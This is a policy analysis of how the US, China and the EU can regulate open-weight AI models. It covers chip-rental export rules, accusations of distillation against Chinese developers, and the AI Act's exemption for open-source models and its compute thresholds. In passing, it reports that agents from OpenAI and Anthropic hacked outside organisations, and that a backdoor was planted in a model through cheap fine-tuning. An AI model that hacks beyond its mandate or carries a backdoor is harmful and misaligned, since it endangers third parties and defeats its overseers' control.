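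That decision would be awkward even among friendly countries. Testers can judge a closed model with its filters on, because customers can't remove them, but they have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its refusals. Two models with the same abilities could therefore get different verdicts, and open-weight developers would call the rule biased. The different treatment would be justified, but it would also benefit Anthropic. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

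Governments can also test a model without the developer's agreement. The British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be published, but they would have no time to do so if a developer published the weights the day it launched the model. Such tests can't stop a release, but defenders can learn from them what capabilities to expect.

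## US controls on chips and distillation

The US government has almost no legal power over an open-weight model once its developer has published it, so in autumn 2026 officials focused on what Chinese developers need to build new models. In September, three security agencies urged American AI companies to stop Chinese rivals from training on their models' answers. In November, the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Press reports suggest that both measures are delaying new Chinese models, but neither affects copies that people have already downloaded. The Chinese government may eventually do more than the US government to limit what developers publish.

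### What US export law covers

In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and also controlled some model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

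BIS deliberately left open-weight models out of the control. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, the agency wrote that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". BIS also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This put the marginal-risk test into law, because the limit for closed models would have risen each time a stronger open-weight model came out. With open-weight models only months behind the frontier, the control would soon have covered little beyond the newest closed models.

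BIS would have controlled a closed model built on an open-weight one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the model's total training operations, whichever was higher. A company that added 10^25 operations to an open-weight model would have needed no licence.

The exclusion for public weights gave developers outside the United States a reason to publish. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the control also covered weights that foreign developers had trained on US-controlled hardware, unless they made those weights public. Publishing would therefore have freed the weights from US licensing, though the rule's chip controls would still have applied.

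BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally withdrew most of the rule, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As a result, no export rule in force names model weights, closed or open.

### Why closed models are easier to control

The US government can still send an order to a single company, as it did in June to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order worked, despite its doubtful legal basis, because one company held the weights and processed every user request.

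US export law generally doesn't restrict published technology, meaning technology that anyone can get and pass on freely. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) goes as far as saying that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that Beijing takes advantage of this. Congress could create such a tool, but officials still couldn't control access by granting or refusing licences, because people who already have the file don't need to ask for anything.

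Officials would have to restrict weights before publication, which raises a First Amendment question for American developers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, can publish from Beijing without asking BIS, so the United States has to rely on controlling what Moonshot needs to train the model.

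### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

Since October 2022 BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it also barred exports to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not say whether this applied when a Chinese company rented time on chips in Malaysia. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers.

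The November rule closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. The rule also covers Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

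Those 760 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model. Even at peak speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount that would have brought a closed model under the 2025 control, and chips run well below peak speed in real training. The same chips would be enough to fine-tune a model or serve it to many customers.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists several provisions against evasion. Splitting chips between sites doesn't avoid the controls if the sites are connected so that they work as one. A Chinese developer can't have a foreign company train a model on its behalf. Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes that the suppliers knew about any Chinese use. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt,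 provided the company files a report. Suppliers also now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

Data centres that were already selling this much computing to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS says it will decide applications case by case. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that will need more American chips.

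### Is renting a chip an export?

Lawyers doubt that BIS has all the power it claims here. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites older BIS advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations. That advice resembles the opinions that weighed against the June order on Fable 5. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to extend its authority. Its support makes the bill stronger evidence against the agency's current reading than the House's action alone.

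BIS now says its 2023 wording always covered renting, at least where a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing. It advises companies that read the wording more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable".

The objection would weaken the chip rule less than the June order. The customers in June received only answers, whereas the chip rule covers American chips shipped abroad, and export law has long let officials refuse a shipment because of how the buyer will use it. The rule is most vulnerable where it requires a data centre to get a licence to keep selling computing on chips it already has. A data centre that challenged this requirement in court and won might still struggle to buy more chips.

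The administration seems divided over the policy. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between departments. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made direct sales easier by replacing a presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent chips in Indonesia might therefore apply to buy some for use in China.

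### Longer waits for Kimi and GLM

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The person thought Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

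The forecast describes the worst case and comes from one unnamed source. Moonshot may get licences, rent smaller amounts of capacity from several unconnected sites, or move some work to Chinese chips, although the source said China did not have enough available capacity to make up the shortfall. Using data centres in Europe would not avoid the licence requirement, which applies everywhere.

Longer gaps between releases help defenders because an open-weight model falls further behind as closed models improve. Suppose each new Kimi model from Moonshot matches the best closed models of four months earlier. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten and averages seven. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to sixteen months and averages ten. Defenders would gain about three months on average, or more if having fewer chips also made Moonshot's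 models weaker. But this assumes that no other developer releases an open-weight model in between, and several other Chinese developers probably will.

Some of those developers are more exposed than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Alibaba, like Moonshot, relies heavily on overseas Nvidia chips. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend chips. Triolo expects 2027 to show whether Huawei's systems can sustain the long training runs that large models need.

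Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that the gap between Chinese and American models will widen in the near term, but that China's industry could become harder to cut off as it adapts to domestic chips. An article in Just Security argues more broadly that export controls may give the US time, but can't determine who leads when developers in many countries are adapting open-weight models.

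### The September accusations

Distillation trains a model on the answers and worked solutions of a stronger one, so a developer with few chips can benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

In their advisory of 8 September, the US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies listed the models each company had targeted, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). They said the companies hid their requests by sending them through cloud platforms, routers and a grey market of resellers, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers (ExecutiveGov,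 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies considered distillation a core part of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Most public evidence of distillation comes from parties with something to gain. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* cites the agencies' estimate that billions of tokens were taken through millions of queries. Anthropic links nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Only Anthropic can see that traffic, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

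Reuters found more independent evidence in over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes firms and universities using American models to produce training data for Qwen and other systems. The documents leave little doubt that the practice is widespread in China, but most concern small specialised models, so they do not show whether the six companies ran covert campaigns.

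China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation of its statement. The ministry called the accusations baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

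The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to disguised accounts and to the extraction of abilities that the provider had chosen to restrict. The ministry's comparison is weaker here, because a company that publishes weights under a permissive licence has largely agreed to let others learn from them, while OpenAI and Anthropic have refused. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

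### How much distillation explains

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

Chan's account of training helps explain the disagreement. A developer first gives a model its basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, and then improves particular skills in post-training, where answers from a stronger model are most useful. If each of the 200 million exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 400 tokens, the average for requests on OpenRouter in 2025, they would total 80 billion tokens. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, so even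 answers ten times as long would add only modestly to that total. However, a model learns far more per token from a frontier model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages.

The best evidence that distillation matters is the reported delays at Chinese developers after American companies made it harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. The chip rule had been in force for only a week when this report appeared, so it can't explain much of the delay. Another source said the safeguards also slowed Moonshot. Yet Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Distillation therefore seems to speed up Chinese developers' work considerably, but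 the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main reason for their progress.

### Blocking distillation without hurting customers

The agencies asked American companies to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful as training data.

An honest customer who is wrongly flagged can complain if their account is closed, but may never find out why if they receive slightly worse answers instead. Such mistakes could be common. If a provider had 100,000 business accounts and 100 of them were distilling, a detector that caught 90 percent of distillers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest customers would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. Providers would need either a much more accurate detector or a second check before altering answers.

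Sharing information looks more useful, because distillers can switch to another company's models. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models now that data from Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to get. Routing platforms could also help, since some distillation traffic passes through them, although Anthropic or OpenAI may see only the router's account.

### Acting before and after publication

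Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For Chinese open-weight models, this favours controls that apply early in a model's life.

| Stage | What the United States can restrict | Who has to cooperate | What gets through |
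|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sales and rental of advanced chips | Chip suppliers and data centres | Chips already in China, Chinese-made chips, small rentals |
| During training | Use of American models' answers | Closed-model providers and routers | Disguised accounts, providers with weak checks |
| At publication | Nothing, if the developer is in China | The Chinese government | Every release that Beijing allows |
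| After publication | American hosting, government use, supplies for the developer's next model | Hosts, agencies and suppliers | Every copy that someone has downloaded |

Chips are easier to control than published model weights because a few companies make or sell nearly all the chips a frontier model needs, while anyone who has the weights can copy them. Errors in chip controls are also easier to correct, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant a licence it first refused, but nobody can withdraw a published model.

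The drawback of acting early is that officials have to decide before they know what the model can do. Refusing chips to Moonshot would delay a harmless Kimi model as much as a dangerous one, and would deprive both defenders and attackers of the model. The controls also apply to models that nobody intends to publish, which matters to Anthropic because it worries about secret military models. They do not restrict open-weight models from American developers, who can buy as many chips as they can afford.

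Scarce chips may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as partly a response to China's shortage of computing power. Publishing a model can let customers and foreign hosts run it on their own machines, and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Tighter chip controls would delay new models, but could also give developers more reason to publish them.

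### Why developers may stop publishing

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed. They pay to train a model, but once its weights are open, any host can sell access to it, and competition among hosts drives the price down. The blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026) argued in May that people should no longer take competitive open-weight models for granted. The commercial pressure to keep models closed is likely to grow as training becomes more expensive.

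Beijing may also restrict the publication of models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, with options including a ban on public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exports of 14 would be prohibited and exports of the other 26 would require a licence. Companies must already register exports of all 40, according to the same article.

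It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as an export under these rules. Companies must register when they license Chinese technology abroad, and an open licence arguably licenses the model to everyone in the world. ChinaTalk notes that regulators seem to be testing how to define the export of an AI model, and that registration will give them better information for the decision.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, interprets the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. In August, Cheung and Wang had predicted a less drastic change, in which Beijing would allow the free release of basic models, review the strongest ones for security, and keep the most sensitive in China. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply but is not yet doing so. Moonshot's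 release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights after the draft came out supports this reading.

Beijing also has reasons to want Chinese developers to keep releasing open models. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning these developers trust and users around the world, though it has cost them revenue. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, predicts that computing power will decide the AI competition between the US and China now that their models are close to parity. If that is right, China would be hurt most by losing the foreign users and hosts who run its models on their own chips.

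A Chinese ban on publishing frontier models would deny new weights to criminals as well as companies, including people whom American limits on use cannot reach. By Raschka's December estimates, the best downloadable model would then have trailed the public frontier by about six months instead of three. Defenders would have more time, but firms that rely on open-weight models would have to accept a weaker model or pay for a closed one. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns companies that Chinese models cannot be switched off from the US but are subject to decisions made in Beijing. Those decisions can affect the next version of K3.1 Pro, but not copies that people have already kept.

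## The EU AI Act and open-weight models

The European Union regulates model developers, while the United States has focused on chips, customers and suppliers. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers any developer who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including developers based in China and those who offer their models for free. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers and demand that they recall a model, although a recall can't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

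### What every provider owes

The Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market its provider. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers "irrespective of whether" they are based in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), first uploading a model to a public download site counts as putting it on the market. Thinking Machines Lab, not Hugging Face, is therefore the provider of Inkling. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

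A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes models that can produce language, or images or video from text, and were trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters. A chess program does not qualify, however much computation was used to train it.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
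|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

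The exempted duties all concern transparency, because a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use is considered transparent already. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the two duties about data remain. For example, Thinking Machines would still have to publish a summary of Inkling's training data, even though the model has an Apache licence.

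### Which licences are open enough

To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it, according to the European Commission. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that make companies negotiate separate terms once they have many users. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial customers to negotiate such terms, according to the House committees' report. The developers of those models would have to provide the full documentation even though anyone can download the weights.

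Developers also lose the exemption if they make money from access to the model, for instance by offering it only on their own paid platform. They can still sell optional services, so Thinking Machines can sell fine-tuning on Tinker while giving the weights away.

A licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A developer can also verify who downloads the model, provided the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. These checks may do little to keep the model from criminals, because the licence must let every user redistribute it, and any verified user could repost the weights for everyone else.

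### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced models and could cause serious, large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological weapons, loss of control and hacking among the Commission's examples. Under Recital 104 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a model from the Act's obligations. This is sensible, because a published model is easier to examine than a closed one both for researchers and for anyone who wants to misuse it.

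The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Inkling shows how the threshold works. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters. If Thinking Machines trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the total would be

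6 × (41 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 7.4 × 10^24

That is below the threshold, so Inkling could keep the exemption. But the provider must also count fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data. If these took another 3 × 10^24 operations, the total would be about 1.04 × 10^25. The provider would then have two weeks to notify the Commission and would have to meet every duty in the table. If all 975 billion parameters had been active for each token, the first step alone would have needed about eighteen times the threshold, so a model's advertised size is a poor guide to its legal class. Estimation error also matters near the threshold, because the European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent.

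The Act's count of training compute largely leaves out distillation. A developer must include the computing that generated the imitated model's answers, but not the computing that trained that model. For example, Anthropic's exchanges with suspected distillers might contain 80 billion tokens. If the imitated model had a trillion active parameters and used two operations per parameter for each token, those answers would add 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold.

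A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make it harmless. This restriction suits open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. However, the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. A developer six months behind the frontier might therefore successfully argue that its new model falls outside the class, even though the same model would clearly have belonged there six months earlier and is just as dangerous now.

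### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider has to document only its own changes. For a model with systemic risk, it takes on the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

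The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall short of the limit. Malicious fine-tuning will too. ProjectDiscovery planted its backdoor in about two and a half hours on one rented graphics card. If the card performed 10^15 operations a second, a generous assumption, the total was 9 × 10^18 operations, less than a three-thousandth of even the lower fallback limit.

The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, and removing refusals is the most foreseeable of all. A developer with systemic-risk duties should therefore assess its model as if users had already removed its refusals, which puts the burden on a party the Commission can identify.

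A developer can also exclude the EU from its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider and has to document training it did not carry out.

### Powers, dates and the Omnibus

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1. The Commission treats a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so an updated version can keep the 2027 deadline.

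The Commission works through its AI Office, which can request information, evaluate a model, demand changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that this could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. The fixed sum is a larger share of turnover for small laboratories, and a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30 percent of that amount.

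The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves the articles on those duties and on the systemic-risk class unchanged. However, it removes the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, a power the 2025 guidelines still mention, so the code for model developers will remain voluntary.

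The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers to inspect business premises and impose daily penalties. The new articles apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, although the web guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the powers as covering model providers. The AI Office could use these powers on a chatbot that Moonshot builds on its own Kimi models, but not on the weights alone.

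Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Omnibus now requires adequate resources for the AI Office but does not set a staffing level.

### Recalling a model that people have copied

The Commission's strongest measures are to have a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures suit a product whose maker controls the supply.

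| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model already published |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The provider blocks customers in the EU | The provider can limit its own downloads and online service; copies elsewhere stay available |
| Withdraw | The provider ends the service in the EU | The provider deletes its official page and stops selling access |
| Recall | Users lose the model when the service ends | The provider asks users to delete their copies, and can't check whether they do |

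If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, the order would bind Moonshot as the model's provider. Independent inference hosts are not normally the provider, so the Commission would need their cooperation or another legal basis to stop them from serving the model.

A recall, like an American ban on business use, would affect ordinary companies but few criminals. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from Moonshot, though officials could at least contact the EU representative that systemic-risk providers must appoint.

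The Omnibus makes some allowance for open releases in another area. Since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Providers of systems not meant for this must prevent and correct misuse, but a recital of the regulation states that corrections must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. The safeguards need only withstand circumvention "without significant technical modification".

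The Act is more useful before a model is published. A developer who expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the guidelines expect it to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so officials could know about a model months before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. The code of practice encourages open-weight developers to put safeguards in place before release, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). But notifying the Commission does not require a developer to wait for approval, so unless it agrees to wait, it can publish the model while officials are still testing it.

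### First requests to Chinese developers

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports, citing Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, that about ten developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and about twenty companies about copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not named them, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai had to answer.

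Accounts differ on the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

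The safety questions also covered how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. An open-weight developer can answer this only for use of the model through its own service.

A request for information comes before any formal case and does not mean that a company has broken the law. No formal case under the Act against an open-weight developer appears to have become public by early December. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, but those were closed models. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January over sexual images made with its Grok tool, but under the Digital Services Act.

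The code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. These are only examples from the Commission's list, so they are weak evidence that no Chinese company signed. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that don't sign have the same duties, but must explain their own methods to the AI Office and can expect more questions.

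### Does the exemption leave gaps?

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines what publishers on Hugging Face write about the EU AI Act. It suggests that some skip compliance because they believe publishing there exempts them, which it does not. Earlier research found that fewer than half of the models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its limits. Publishers who mention the Act often use a sentence or two to claim compliance, or pass responsibility to users, without explaining how they meet its requirements.

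The Commission could correctly argue that, legally, the problem is these publishers breaking the rules, not the exemption. In practice, though, a small office can't review every upload, and the exemption removes the requirement for documents that might have helped it spot a dangerous one.

Other models fall outside the systemic-risk class. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model, could make biological weapons easier to develop, but cannot be placed in that class because it does not seem to count as general-purpose. The paper attributes this to ambiguous wording in the Act and the Commission's narrow reading of it. The Commission can revise its guidelines but not the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

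The Act's training-compute threshold is its weak point on hacking, because even a small model such as GLM-5.3-Flash can build a working exploit. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, which in principle solves the problem. But designation takes time, and if officials wait for evidence from users, the weights will already be public.

### Do the duties deter European releases?

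The opposite criticism is that the rules discourage developers from publishing in Europe. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model loses the exemption and also takes on the most expensive duties, so it has a reason to train a smaller model, keep the weights closed or exclude the EU from its licence. Virkkunen wants European base models so that the EU depends less on American and Chinese ones, but an open-weight model good enough to replace Kimi K3 would probably fall into the most heavily regulated class.

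The European Commission replies that most developers never reach the systemic-risk class and that most people who fine-tune a model never become providers. It also promises particular consideration for companies releasing their first systemic-risk model and invites them to contact the AI Office during training. Mistral, the European developer with the most to lose, signed the code of practice.

Mistral's signature and Meta's refusal don't show how many models developers would have published without the Act. The Act probably does little to deter ordinary open releases, because a copyright policy and a data summary are cheap compared with training. Deterrence is more plausible for a European company close to the threshold, which can't avoid the Commission as easily as a rival in Beijing can. If the AI Office fined Mistral while Chinese developers ignored its letters, Europeans could still download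 the Chinese weights, and the Act would have weakened the supplier that the office can supervise best.
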